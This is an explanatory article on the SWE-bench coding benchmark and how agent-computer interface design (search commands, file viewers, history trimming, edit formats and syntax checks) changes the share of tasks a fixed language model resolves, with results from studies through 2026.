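# Agent-computer interfaces and SWE-bench scores: how tools change what a fixed model resolves

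## SWE-bench, coding agents and the interface between model and computer

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests whether language models can repair real software. Its tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code, and each requires a change that a human programmer once made, usually a bug fix or a missing feature. The main score is the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks for which the model's change passes all the graded tests.

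A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to work on a codebase. This software, called a harness or scaffold, shows the model files, runs the commands it writes and ends the attempt. A model working step by step inside a harness is called an agent, and the part of the harness through which it issues commands and receives information is the agent-computer interface. A SWE-bench score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues found that, on a 300-task subset of the benchmark, an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo resolved 64% more tasks through a purpose-built interface than through an ordinary Linux command line. It resolved more than six times as many as in a setup where it had to answer in a single reply, but that figure also includes the benefit of working in steps.

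### How a task is built and graded

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. They selected pull requests that had been merged into the project, resolved an issue (a public bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. For each of the 11,407 remaining candidates, they ran the pull request's tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept only candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing. The final benchmark has 2,294 tasks.

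Every task starts from a base commit, a saved snapshot of the repository from just before the fix. The human change is split into two patches, which are files listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. One patch holds the new tests, and the other, called the gold patch, holds the repair. The model gets the snapshot and the text of the issue, but neither patch. In the median task, the issue runs to 140 words, the codebase has nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, and the human repair changes about 15 lines in a single function, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

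The grader resets the repository to the base commit, installs the project, applies the test patch and then the model's patch, and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model's patch fixes the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch gets no credit unless all of these tests pass, and a missing test counts as a failure. In one 2023 run, 1,078 of Claude 2's patches applied without error. Of these, 110 resolved their task, and another 26 fixed the issue but broke something that used to work.

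A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how SWE-bench works from issue to grade. A user had reported that `HuberRegressor`, a routine for fitting a line to data, crashed with a type error when the input columns held true/false values. The user expected the routine to convert them to numbers, as the library's ordinary linear regression does. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the issue and code from the files that the human fix had edited. The model wrote a small helper function that converts true/false columns to decimals and called it at the start of the fitting step. The maintainers had done this more neatly by passing an extra argument to an existing checking function. One test, `test_huber_bool`, had to go from failing to passing, and nine others had to keep passing. Claude 2's patch passed all ten, so the task counts as resolved regardless of the patch's style.

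### The versions of the benchmark and where they stand in 2026

Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so Jimenez and colleagues also offer SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. Yang and colleagues used Lite for their experiments on individual parts of the interface.

The quality of the tasks was a harder problem than the cost. Some tests required details that nobody could guess from the issue, and some issues were too vague to establish a single correct behaviour. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers for each task, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented the result, and this version became the one that AI companies routinely quoted when they released a model.

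In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, and the first is faulty tasks. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, from the code checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a good fix that uses a different name fails. The 2023 selection had a filter against such tasks, but it evidently missed this one. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would be faulty. That is well above the 5–10% error rate estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its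 own evaluations. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the tasks and their solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact wording from the issue, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier, and its output included the line numbers of the change.

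OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a successor from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Frontier models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI then audited this set too. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers marked 249. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the broken share at about 30% and withdrew the recommendation after about five months.

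In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving a set of 642. They accepted a repair made in the engineers' review only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, had solved the task from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of V2 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolves 99.1%, both running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Some of this performance may come from memory, because the fixes were public before these models existed. The V2 protocol cuts the agent off from the internet but cannot remove what a model learned in training. Even so, the low scores of 2023, when the best result on the original SWE-bench was 1.96%, no longer describe current models. They remain useful as evidence of how an interface affected the models of the time.

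### From a single reply to a loop

In the first SWE-bench experiments, a search program picked files whose words matched the issue, and the model wrote a patch from them in a single reply. The model could not open other files, run the code or find out whether its patch was malformed. This setup is called the retrieval baseline.

SWE-agent, the harness that Yang and colleagues built, has the model work in steps. It first sends a message describing the available commands and the reply format, sometimes followed by a demonstration, a worked example of a solved task. It then sends the issue with practical tips, such as reproducing the bug before trying to fix it. Each reply from the model contains a thought, usually a few sentences of reasoning, and exactly one command. The harness runs the command in a container, an isolated Linux environment, and sends back the resulting text, called the observation.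 This repeats until the model gives the command `submit`, and the harness gathers all the edits into a patch. The complete record of an attempt is called its trajectory. GPT-4 Turbo's successful trajectories on the full benchmark had a median of 12 steps.

One of them concerns requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. A user on Python 3.4 had passed the method name GET as raw bytes instead of text. The library turned this into the literal string `b'GET'`, and the server returned a 404 "Not Found" error. GPT-4 Turbo looked for the file `sessions.py` and chose the copy in the library's source directory over the one in the build directory. It searched the file for the conversion function, which led it to line 428. It edited the code there to turn bytes into plain text before the conversion, then wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with a bytes method. The script printed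 200, the code for success. The model deleted the script and submitted the patch, which passed the hidden tests. With the retrieval baseline, the model could have written the same edit if the search program had picked the right file, but it could not have tested it.

In a run like this the work divides roughly as follows.

| Part | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Model | The thoughts and the commands, written on the basis of whatever text the harness has supplied so far |
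| Agent-computer interface | The commands on offer and their documentation, the format of the observations, and the record of earlier steps that the model gets to see |
| Rest of the harness | The container, general instructions and tips, the spending limit ($4 per task in SWE-agent), the rule that ends an attempt after three malformed replies in a row, and the collection of the final patch |
| Benchmark | The repository snapshot, the issue text and the hidden tests |

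The interface is hard to separate from the rest of the harness. Yang and colleagues count prompt templates, including the tips in them, among the interface's configurable parts, so a gain they credit to the interface may come partly from good advice in the prompt. Dan and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each score to a "system", which they define as the combination of a model, its reasoning-effort setting and its scaffold.

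The agent loop has changed little since 2024. In the harness Epoch AI used in 2026, the model takes one action, receives the output and then takes another. After every turn, the harness shows how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model has left. The tools are a shell, a file editor and a command for applying patches. Epoch AI also blocks network access and deletes any repository history later than the issue, because an agent could otherwise look up the human fix.

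Interface designers worry about length because each model call in the loop resends the whole conversation so far, so the total number of input tokens grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 210,000 tokens over 20 turns and 820,000 over 40. Providers can cache the repeated part, which lowers the price, but a long file printed at turn three is still in the input at turn thirty unless the harness removes it.

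### The agent-computer interface and its four principles

Yang and colleagues coined the term "agent-computer interface" for an abstraction layer that gives the agent a simplified set of controls for the computer. The interface specifies which commands the model can give and how the computer's state comes back as text. It also keeps the history of commands and observations, and at each step combines that history with the instructions into a single input for the model.

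The case for building an agent-computer interface rests on an analogy with human programmers. A programmer could do everything from a bare Linux command line, but editors such as VSCode and PyCharm make the work faster and more accurate by highlighting syntax, flagging errors and helping with navigation. Yang and colleagues argue that language models are a new kind of user, with different needs from the people those editors suit. The models of 2024 could not interpret screen images well enough to operate a graphical editor. A person can also skip the irrelevant half of a screen with little effort, but a model has to process all the text it receives, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse. The bare command line suits a model poorly too, because it has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file and gives no warning when an edit breaks the code.

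The researchers held the model fixed and changed the interface. They read trajectories from a few hand-picked development tasks to find where the agent got stuck, then adjusted the commands and feedback. For settings such as the number of lines visible at once, they systematically compared options on 37 tasks. They drew four principles from this work.

1. Actions should be simple. Many shell commands have dozens of options, while SWE-agent's own commands have few options and short documentation.
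2. Actions should be compact. A frequent operation such as an edit should take one step, where a poor design would need a string of small ones.
3. Feedback should be informative but concise. After a command that printed nothing, agents often ran further commands to find out whether it had worked, so SWE-agent returns a sentence confirming that the command ran and produced no output.
4. Guardrails should keep errors from spreading. SWE-agent checks edits to Python files for syntax errors and discards an edit that introduces one.

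The first two principles conflict somewhat, because a command that does more in one step tends to need more arguments. SWE-agent's `edit`, for example, takes a start line, an end line and the replacement text. The list doesn't specify how to balance the two principles, and in practice the balance came from trial and error.

The principles also come from watching one generation of models make mistakes, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, although the same interface worked with Claude 3 Opus. Some of the reasoning behind them should hold for later models, since irrelevant text still takes up tokens. The claim that a model needs better tools than a plain shell has held up less well. Dan and colleagues report that in 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3 resolved 97.5% of Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool runs shell commands.

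## What the model is shown: search results, file views and history

SWE-agent's search commands, file viewer and history handling control how much text reaches the model. Yang and colleagues tested each with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. They used GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, where the model resolved 54 tasks (18.0%) with the complete interface. That score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between designs could be partly due to chance.

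### Search

Before an agent can fix anything it has to find the code. In a plain Linux shell it can walk through the folders, listing each one and printing files, but this takes many steps. The text-search program `grep` is faster, although a common word can bring back pages of irrelevant lines. SWE-agent adds three simpler commands:

- `find_file` takes a file name and returns the path of every file with that name.
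- `search_dir` takes a string and returns the files in a directory that contain it, with the number of matches in each.
- `search_file` takes a string and returns the matching lines of a single file, with their line numbers.

File names and file contents have separate search commands because a bug report may mention either. `search_dir` leaves out the matching lines, which keeps its output short. In a task from pvlib, a library for modeling solar power, a search for `APPARENT_ZENITH_MODELS` returned only three paths and their match counts (one, two and one). Running `search_file` on the file with two matches then printed lines 12 and 15.

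If a search produces more than 50 results, SWE-agent shows none of them and prompts the model to write a more specific query. This keeps excess text out of the model's context but requires another model call.

When Yang and colleagues removed the three commands and left the agent with the shell's own search tools, it resolved 15.7% of the tasks. That is seven tasks fewer than with the full interface, too small a gap to settle whether the commands helped. A third design did much worse, resolving 36 tasks (12.0%). Like the search function in editors such as Vim and VSCode, it showed one match at a time, with a few lines of code around it, and the agent could call `next` or `prev` to move through the list. In principle this saves a step, since the agent can start editing as soon as the right match appears.

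When the search tool showed one match at a time, GPT-4 Turbo tended to call `next` until it had seen every match, whereas a person would try a better query after a few useless ones. Each call used a step and added another excerpt to the history, so a long list could exhaust the spending limit or the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. The $4 limit generally ended a run after 30 to 40 steps, so a query with 40 matches could use up the whole attempt. The summarized search returns the same list in one step. The one-by-one design was worse than no special search because an agent using `grep` got all its matches together instead of spending a step on each.

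The summarized commands also had failures. In one pylint task, the bug involved an option called `--notes`, so the model ran `search_dir "--notes"`. SWE-agent passed the string to `grep`, which parsed it as a command-line option because of the leading dashes and printed an error. SWE-agent then added the line `No matches found for "--notes"`, which was false. The model identified the problem but ran the same command again, with the same result. On the third try it searched for `notes` and got 24 matches in 11 files. It opened the file with the most matches (nine), which was the right one.

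Yang and colleagues also checked whether the agent changed the same files as the human fix. They used the F1 score, which is 100% when the two sets of files are identical and falls with each missed or extra file. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo scored 59.05%, compared with 45.47% for the retrieval baseline with Claude 3 Opus. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the search commands, because the models also differ and an agent can correct its first guess after reading the file.

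### The file view

The `open` command takes a path and an optional line number, and returns a window of at most 100 numbered lines. A header gives the file's path and total length, and notes above and below the window show how many lines are hidden. The agent can jump to a line with `goto` or move one window at a time with `scroll_down` and `scroll_up`.

In the requests task described earlier, `open` displayed the first 100 of the 671 lines in `sessions.py`, and the faulty call wasn't among them. `search_file` found the function's name on line 16, in an import, and on line 428, in the call. The command `goto 428` then displayed lines 413 to 512, with notes that 412 lines lay above and 159 below. The model reached the call and the code around it after viewing less than a third of the file.

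The shell can also print part of a file, but it doesn't keep track of the agent's place. An agent that has printed lines 1 to 100 has to work out the next range and retype the command. Yang and colleagues found that models made mistakes in this kind of arithmetic, and designed the viewer to remember the position. The viewer also shows line numbers, which the edit command takes as arguments, so the agent doesn't have to work them out when editing.

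The size of the window made a large difference. The agent resolved 18.0% of the tasks with 100 lines, 14.3% with 30 lines and 12.7% when `open` returned the entire file. In the earlier comparison on 37 development tasks, GPT-4 Turbo also did worse with 200 lines than with 100, by 1.6 to 4.9 points depending on the other settings. Claude 3 Opus did better with 200 lines in two settings and worse in two. One hundred lines was therefore a good choice for GPT-4 Turbo, but there is little reason to expect it to suit other models.

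The whole-file view seems to do worse because it gives the agent too much text. One file in sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has 3,093 lines, about thirty times as many as the window holds. Until the history rules remove that text, the agent has to process it again at every step and pick out the relevant part. A 30-line window probably does worse because it shows too little. Many functions are longer than that, so the agent needs more steps to read one and may edit it after seeing only part of it.

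Even the 100-line window depends on the model moving it sensibly. Another sympy issue concerned the type that the library reports for a derivative. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced the bug, guessed at several file names and finally searched for `class Derivative`, which gave one result. The class is many hundreds of lines long, and the model scrolled through the file until its budget ran out, then submitted nothing. The prompt included advice to use `goto` instead of scrolling repeatedly, but this only helps an agent that knows which line it wants. The human fix overrode a property that `Derivative` inherits from another class, so the agent also needed to look outside the code it was scrolling through.

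### The history of earlier steps

SWE-agent's history keeps all the model's thoughts and commands but only the last five observations in full. The harness replaces each older observation with a single line such as `Old output omitted (101 lines)`, so the history still shows that the model opened a file, but not what the file contained. When the model produces a valid reply after a malformed one, the harness removes the malformed reply from the history so that the model doesn't imitate it in later steps.

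Collapsing old output could help by shortening each call, which gives the agent more steps before it reaches a spending limit or fills its context window. It could also help by removing text that could mislead the model, such as a view of a file from before the last edit. But the agent may need something it can no longer see, and then has to use a step to fetch it again.

With the full history, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 15.0% of SWE-bench Lite, nine fewer tasks than with the collapsed history. On the development tasks, collapsing the history raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in all four settings, but only by 1.0 to 2.1 points. For Claude 3 Opus, the change ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 1.3. Collapsing helped fairly consistently, but a gain of three points looks like the upper end.

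The demonstration is the only long text that SWE-agent deliberately keeps in the prompt throughout. It shows a solved task, a rounding bug in the Python library marshmallow. Without the demonstration, SWE-agent's resolve rate fell to 16.3%, or 49 tasks. The agent that used an ordinary Linux shell lost more without its demonstration, falling from 11.0% to 7.3%. This fits the claim by Yang and colleagues that simple, well-documented commands reduce the need for examples, although the two drops differ by only about two points. They suspect that a demonstration mainly teaches the model to format its commands correctly and are unsure whether it teaches anything about fixing bugs.

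### Does trimming the history still help newer models?

A year later, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *The Complexity Trap*. They ran SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with three models, two of them with and without extended reasoning. They compared the full history with a version that kept the last ten observations and replaced older ones with a placeholder. The context windows ranged from 122,000 to 1 million tokens, and a run could last up to 250 turns.

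| Model | Resolved, full history | Resolved, last ten observations | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | $1.12 → $0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | $0.51 → $0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | $1.29 → $0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | $0.41 → $0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | $0.56 → $0.24 |

The cost fell by at least half in four of the five setups. The resolve rate rose in three and fell in two, and the only statistically significant change was the four-point drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's resolve rate had improved with a shorter history, but these setups did not reliably show the same gain.

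In a preliminary run, Lindenbauer and colleagues found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn, so removing old ones saves a lot. In the earlier example, each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes 820,000 input tokens over 40 turns. If each turn shrinks to 160 tokens once it is more than ten turns old, the total falls to about 430,000. The input still grows with every turn because the thoughts and commands stay, but much more slowly.

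Another way to shorten the history is to have a language model summarize the older turns. In these experiments, summaries did no better overall than the placeholders. They matched or slightly beat them in some setups but scored five points lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Summaries also tended to make runs longer. With Qwen3-Coder, they increased the average number of turns by 15% compared with keeping the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures the signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop.

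How much history to keep depends on the harness. When the researchers applied the ten-observation rule to OpenHands, another open-source harness, the resolve rate dropped sharply on a 50-task sample and recovered only after they tuned the number. They attribute the drop to OpenHands keeping failed attempts in the history, whereas SWE-agent deletes them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful material.

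An agent that keeps too little of its history can score lower and use more tokens than one that keeps everything. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) compares the two on 40 agent tasks from four domains. An agent restricted to its last five results averaged 56.39 points out of 100, against 67.54 with its full history, and it used 56% more tokens. This is probably because it kept repeating work whose results had been removed from its history. With the last 20 results it scored 68.67, about the same as the unrestricted agent. Five observations worked well for GPT-4 Turbo in runs of a dozen steps, but they seem too few for an agent on a long task.

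### A controlled test in a small context window

The largest recent gain comes from an experiment in which the model was short of space. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a coding harness called Yuj. The control gives the model the entire conversation and ends the run when it no longer fits in the context window. The other configuration, the treatment, differs in three respects:

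- Once the prompt fills half the window, the harness shortens older tool results. The newest four stay complete. Older ones keep their beginning and end, and the permitted length halves each time a result's age doubles.
- A checker looks for signs of stalled work, such as the same command failing again or repeated reading without an edit. When it finds one, the harness tells the model to try something else.
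- The harness rewrites test commands into the expected form, blocks forbidden commands and trims oversized setup output.

In one run on a Django task, the shortening rule cut a tool result from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness keeps the full text in its records but shows the model only the shortened version.

The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that Lewis ran locally in a compressed four-bit form. Both configurations attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, once each, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. Lewis repeated the comparison with three sizes of context window.

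| Context window | Tasks resolved, control | Tasks resolved, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, 34 tasks were solved only under the treatment and 5 only under the control, a difference far too large to be chance if the tasks are independent. But tasks from the same project resemble each other, and when Lewis counted projects instead of tasks and corrected for multiple tests, the gain just missed significance. The gain is more convincing because it also appeared with other models. Without retuning, the same treatment raised the number of resolved tasks from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 16 to 25 for Nemotron and from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8. On 316 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with a window of 49,152 tokens, Qwen3.6's count rose from 31 to 72.

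With GPT-5.5, the control had the same outcome as mini-SWE-agent on 87.6% of the 500 Verified tasks, so the treatment was not outperforming an unusually bad harness.

The experiment tested the three changes only together, so it can't isolate the effect of shortened history. In the logs for the smallest window, shortening took effect in 140 of the 169 runs and command rewriting in 117, but the checker found stalled work in only 31. This suggests that the reminders account for only a limited part of the gain and that the command safeguards may account for more.

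Most of the benefit seems to come from letting the agent work for longer. In the control condition, many runs filled the context window and stopped before the model had finished, some before it had changed any source code. The treatment roughly doubled the number of model turns, from 3,280 to 6,517 across the 169 tasks. Lewis also estimated how much reading a task could require before half the runs ended without an edit. On the Verified tasks, the treatment raised that amount about two and a half times.

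With a window of 262,144 tokens, fewer than 1% of the runs reached the limit, and the treatment's advantage on SWE-bench Verified disappeared. The control with the large window resolved 30 more tasks than the treatment with the small one, although this comparison is less exact because Lewis ran the different window sizes at different times. An evaluator who has access to a large window would do better to use it than to copy the treatment in a small one. The four models were fairly small, and Lewis tested no hosted frontier model.

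Old text may still distract a model even when it fits in the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this decline in reasoning quality "context rot" and puts the useful length of a context window often far below its official limit. The wide-window result from Lewis is weak evidence against it, because the treatment starts shortening the prompt only when it fills half the window, or about 131,000 of 262,144 tokens. The treatment reduced the average prompt by only about 7% per turn, so the model read nearly the same text in both configurations.

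The experiments by Lindenbauer and colleagues are a better test of distraction because they removed old observations after ten turns, regardless of how much context space was left. If old output had seriously hurt performance, all five setups should have improved. The mixed results suggest that trimming the history mainly saves money when models have plenty of context space.

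## How the model edits files, and what syntax checks prevent

In the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo resolved with SWE-agent, `edit` was the most common command at every turn but one from turn 5 to turn 31. Yang and colleagues report that models typically struggled with editing more than with any other action.

### Editing through a plain shell

A model working in a Linux shell without an interactive editor has two main ways to change a file. It can overwrite the file with a complete new version, but then to change four lines of a 3,000-line file it must reproduce all the others without error. It can also use `sed`, a program that applies short editing instructions to a file and works well for changing one line. For a longer change, the model has to chain several calls or put the new lines into a single command, with every quotation mark, line break and leading space formatted correctly for the shell.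 This is riskier in Python, where indentation is part of the language and one extra or missing space can stop the whole file from running.

Neither method shows the model what changed, either. A `sed` command prints nothing whether it makes the right edit, matches no text, or changes the wrong line, so the model has to print the file to check. Yang and colleagues saw agents get an argument wrong and then struggle to repair the damage.

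### SWE-agent's edit command

SWE-agent's `edit` command replaces a range of lines with new text in the file open in the viewer, so a change of any length takes one step.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with `diophantine.py`, the 3,093-line sympy file mentioned earlier, which sorts equations into types. Starting at line 404, the code assigned the type `general_sum_even` to any equation of degree above 3 whose coefficients were all 1. To make the code also check that all the powers were the same, GPT-4 Turbo used the command `edit 404:407` and rewrote the block with an extra condition in its first line. The model could read both line numbers in the file viewer and had to reproduce only two lines of existing code.

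After each edit to a Python file, SWE-agent runs flake8, a program that checks Python code, with most of its rules switched off. The remaining rules cover syntax errors, bad indentation, duplicate arguments and undefined names, so the "syntax check" covers slightly more than syntax. If flake8 finds nothing, the edit stays and the viewer shows the new lines with the code around them. If it finds an error, SWE-agent undoes the edit and returns a message containing the error, the edited code and the original code.

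The researchers tried leaving out parts of this message. Without the error, the model might misdiagnose its mistake, and without the rejected code, it repeated the same command more often. When the original code was missing, the model had to look back several turns to find it, and sometimes wrote its next edit as if the faulty version were still in the file.

The check can also obstruct deliberate changes. In a pvlib task, one edit dropped the argument `orientation_strategy` from the first line of a function whose body still used that name, so flake8 reported the name as undefined and SWE-agent rejected the edit. The rejection prevented a bug if the model had left the argument out by accident. But to remove the argument deliberately, the model would have had to delete every use of the name first, in a function too long to fit in the viewer's window.

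### What the command and the check contributed

GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite (54 tasks) with both the edit command and the syntax check, 15.0% (45 tasks) without the check, and 10.3% (31 tasks) without the edit command. Removing the edit command caused the largest drop in any of the ablations, and that drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The three-point effect of the check is less certain because the standard error is about two points.

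The agent without an edit command still had SWE-agent's search commands and file viewer, but it did no better than the agent with only a plain shell, which resolved 33 tasks. In this harness, the other tools helped little without a workable way to edit. This doesn't mean the editor produced the whole gain over the shell, because good search and a good file viewer may help only an agent that can act on what it finds.

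### Which failures an interface can remove

Yang and colleagues call an edit "failed" if the syntax check rejected it. Even with the full interface, 1,185 of the 2,294 runs on the full benchmark (51.7%) had at least one failed edit. Among those runs, the median number of failed edits was three and the maximum was 33.

Any attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection. These figures imply that just over a fifth of attempts failed the first time. The agent made an average of 2.2 failed edits when it recovered, and 5.6 when it moved on without succeeding. The drop doesn't prove that one failure causes the next, since difficult edits are more likely both to fail at first and to keep failing. Still, many agents were clearly stuck, and a model may well repeat faulty code that it has just written and can still see.

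To see how much this mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o sort 248 unresolved runs on SWE-bench Lite into nine categories. In 23.4% of them, the agent went into a loop of failing edits. In 52.0%, it edited a reasonable place, but the change was wrong or too narrow, for example fixing only the case in the issue. The remaining runs had other problems, such as never opening the right file or running out of budget. These shares are rough, because the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on only 15 runs, where 87% matched.

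A better command, a clearer error message or a less strict edit format could end the loops in which the agent repeatedly fails to get its intended change into the file. The interface can do much less about a wrong fix. flake8 cannot check whether the new condition in `diophantine.py` is correct, so a wrong condition passes if it is valid Python. Running the code can expose some of these mistakes, but only if the model tests the case that fails.

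Edit loops affected 58 of the 300 tasks, or 23.4% of the failures. Removing the loops would not have resolved all 58, because the agent would still have needed a correct fix. It resolved about 21% of the other 242 tasks. At that rate, it would have resolved about 12 of the 58, raising its score by four points. The gain might have been smaller, since loops probably happen more often on hard tasks.

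Results on HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging problems, also suggest that edit mechanics were not the main obstacle. Each problem is a single short file with a local bug, so the agent has no large codebase to search. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 87.7% of the Python problems using the same `edit` command and nearly the same configuration.

### From line numbers to quoted text

The weakness of `edit` is that the model has to give the right line numbers. Every edit that adds or removes a line shifts the numbers below it, and SWE-agent's prompt includes a warning that it is easy to specify a wrong one. The main alternative is to have the model quote the old text and the tool find it.

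In January 2025, Anthropic described the two tools its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to score 49% on SWE-bench Verified. One runs shell commands, and the other views, creates and edits files. To change a file, the model supplies `old_str`, the exact text to remove, and `new_str`, the text to put in its place. The tool makes the change only if `old_str` occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returns an error message so that the model can try again. Anthropic tried several ways of specifying edits and found string replacement the most reliable, but gives no figures for the others.

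Anthropic's engineers also tested the tool descriptions for ways a model might misread them, then rewrote them to prevent those mistakes. In the shell tool's description, they explained how to escape special characters and run a command in the background, and stated that the model has no internet access. Models sometimes got relative file paths wrong after moving out of the project's main directory, so the engineers changed the edit tool to accept only absolute paths, which point to the same file from any directory. This follows the same reasoning as SWE-agent's guardrails, except that requiring absolute paths prevents the mistake before the model makes it. The post doesn't measure the effect of any of these changes separately, so we don't know how much they contributed to the 49% score.

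In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) more directly compare ways to mark an edit's location. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, to write edits in different formats and tested them on five sets of editing problems. The model that rewrote the whole program solved 57.1% on average, and one that located each change by quoting the lines around it solved 54.4%. The model that wrote standard unified diffs, the format Git displays, solved only 33.2%. Unified diffs locate changes by line number, but printing line numbers beside the input code raised the result to just 37.7%.

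This is a harder test of line numbers than `edit` would be. A unified diff also states the length of each changed block, as *Diff-XYZ* (2025) points out, so the model has to calculate some numbers as well as copy others from the screen. Rewriting the whole program looks best partly because the benchmark ignores how much text the model has to output, which would be prohibitive for a file like `diophantine.py`.

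Quoted text can fail in two ways. The first is that it matches more than one place, which Anthropic's exactly-once rule addresses. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) shows that this can happen without any mistake by a model. In its experiment, a program applied 97 known edits written in the search-and-replace style of the coding assistant Aider. Eleven went wrong, all because the search text occurred more than once and the program changed the first match. Under Anthropic's rule, the tool would have rejected those edits, and a model could then have quoted a few more lines to identify the right place.

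The code the model quotes may also match nothing in the file, perhaps because the model got a space wrong. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine matching rules in turn. The first requires an exact match. Later ones ignore spaces at the ends of lines, then differences in indentation. Two of them find a block by its first and last lines and require only that the middle be similar. Loose matching saves retries but brings back some of the risk that strict matching removed, because the tool may replace code that the model never quoted.

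### Patches, hash tags and a tenfold gain

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a different format called `apply_patch`. The model writes the whole change as one block of text that must follow OpenAI's own variant of a diff. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), Can Bölük guesses that OpenAI adapts its Codex models to produce this format. Other companies' models handle it badly. In Bölük's benchmark, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed.

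Bölük, a security researcher who maintains an open-source coding harness, proposes tagging each line so that the model doesn't have to count lines or quote code. When the model reads a file, the tool shows each line with its number and a short hash, a code of two or three characters computed from the line's content. The second line might have the tag `2:f1`. To change it, the model asks the tool to replace line `2:f1` and supplies the new text. If the file has changed since the model read it, the hash will usually no longer match, and the tool rejects the edit. As with SWE-agent's `edit`, the model never has to repeat the old code, but here the tool is likely to catch a wrong line number.

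One experiment compared three ways of editing files (hash tags, string replacement and patches) on 180 tasks. Each task used a random file from React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces, with a small bug added, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return. The model received a plain-English description of the bug, which could name the function, and had to restore the file. The grader formatted the result and the original before comparing them. Each model attempted each task three times, starting afresh each time. The write-up gives the number of models as 15 in its title but 16 in its text.

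Patches did worst for nearly every model, and hash tags matched or beat string replacement for most. Grok Code Fast 1 changed the most, rising from 6.7% to 68.3%. Grok 4 Fast used 61% fewer output tokens because it stopped retrying failed edits. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3%, which Bölük puts 5.0 points above Google's own best approach.

The tenfold gain came from changing only the edit tool, but it is measured against the patch format. It shows how badly a model can do with a format that doesn't suit it, but is much weaker evidence of how hash tags compare with the string replacement that most harnesses already use. The tasks also exaggerate the importance of editing. Their descriptions point to the bug and explain what is wrong, so the model has little to search for or diagnose and mostly has to get a small change into the file. On SWE-bench, a model that writes a perfect edit can still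 fail because it misunderstood the problem. The grader could also count a correct fix as wrong if it differed from the original code. Bölük designed the hash-tag format, the tasks and the grading.

These details get lost when others cite the number. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists it in a table of harness effects as a roughly tenfold gain on "coding benchmarks" for a "fixed model". The entry doesn't name Grok Code Fast 1 or the patch format, and it appears alongside SWE-bench results of 2 to 16 points.

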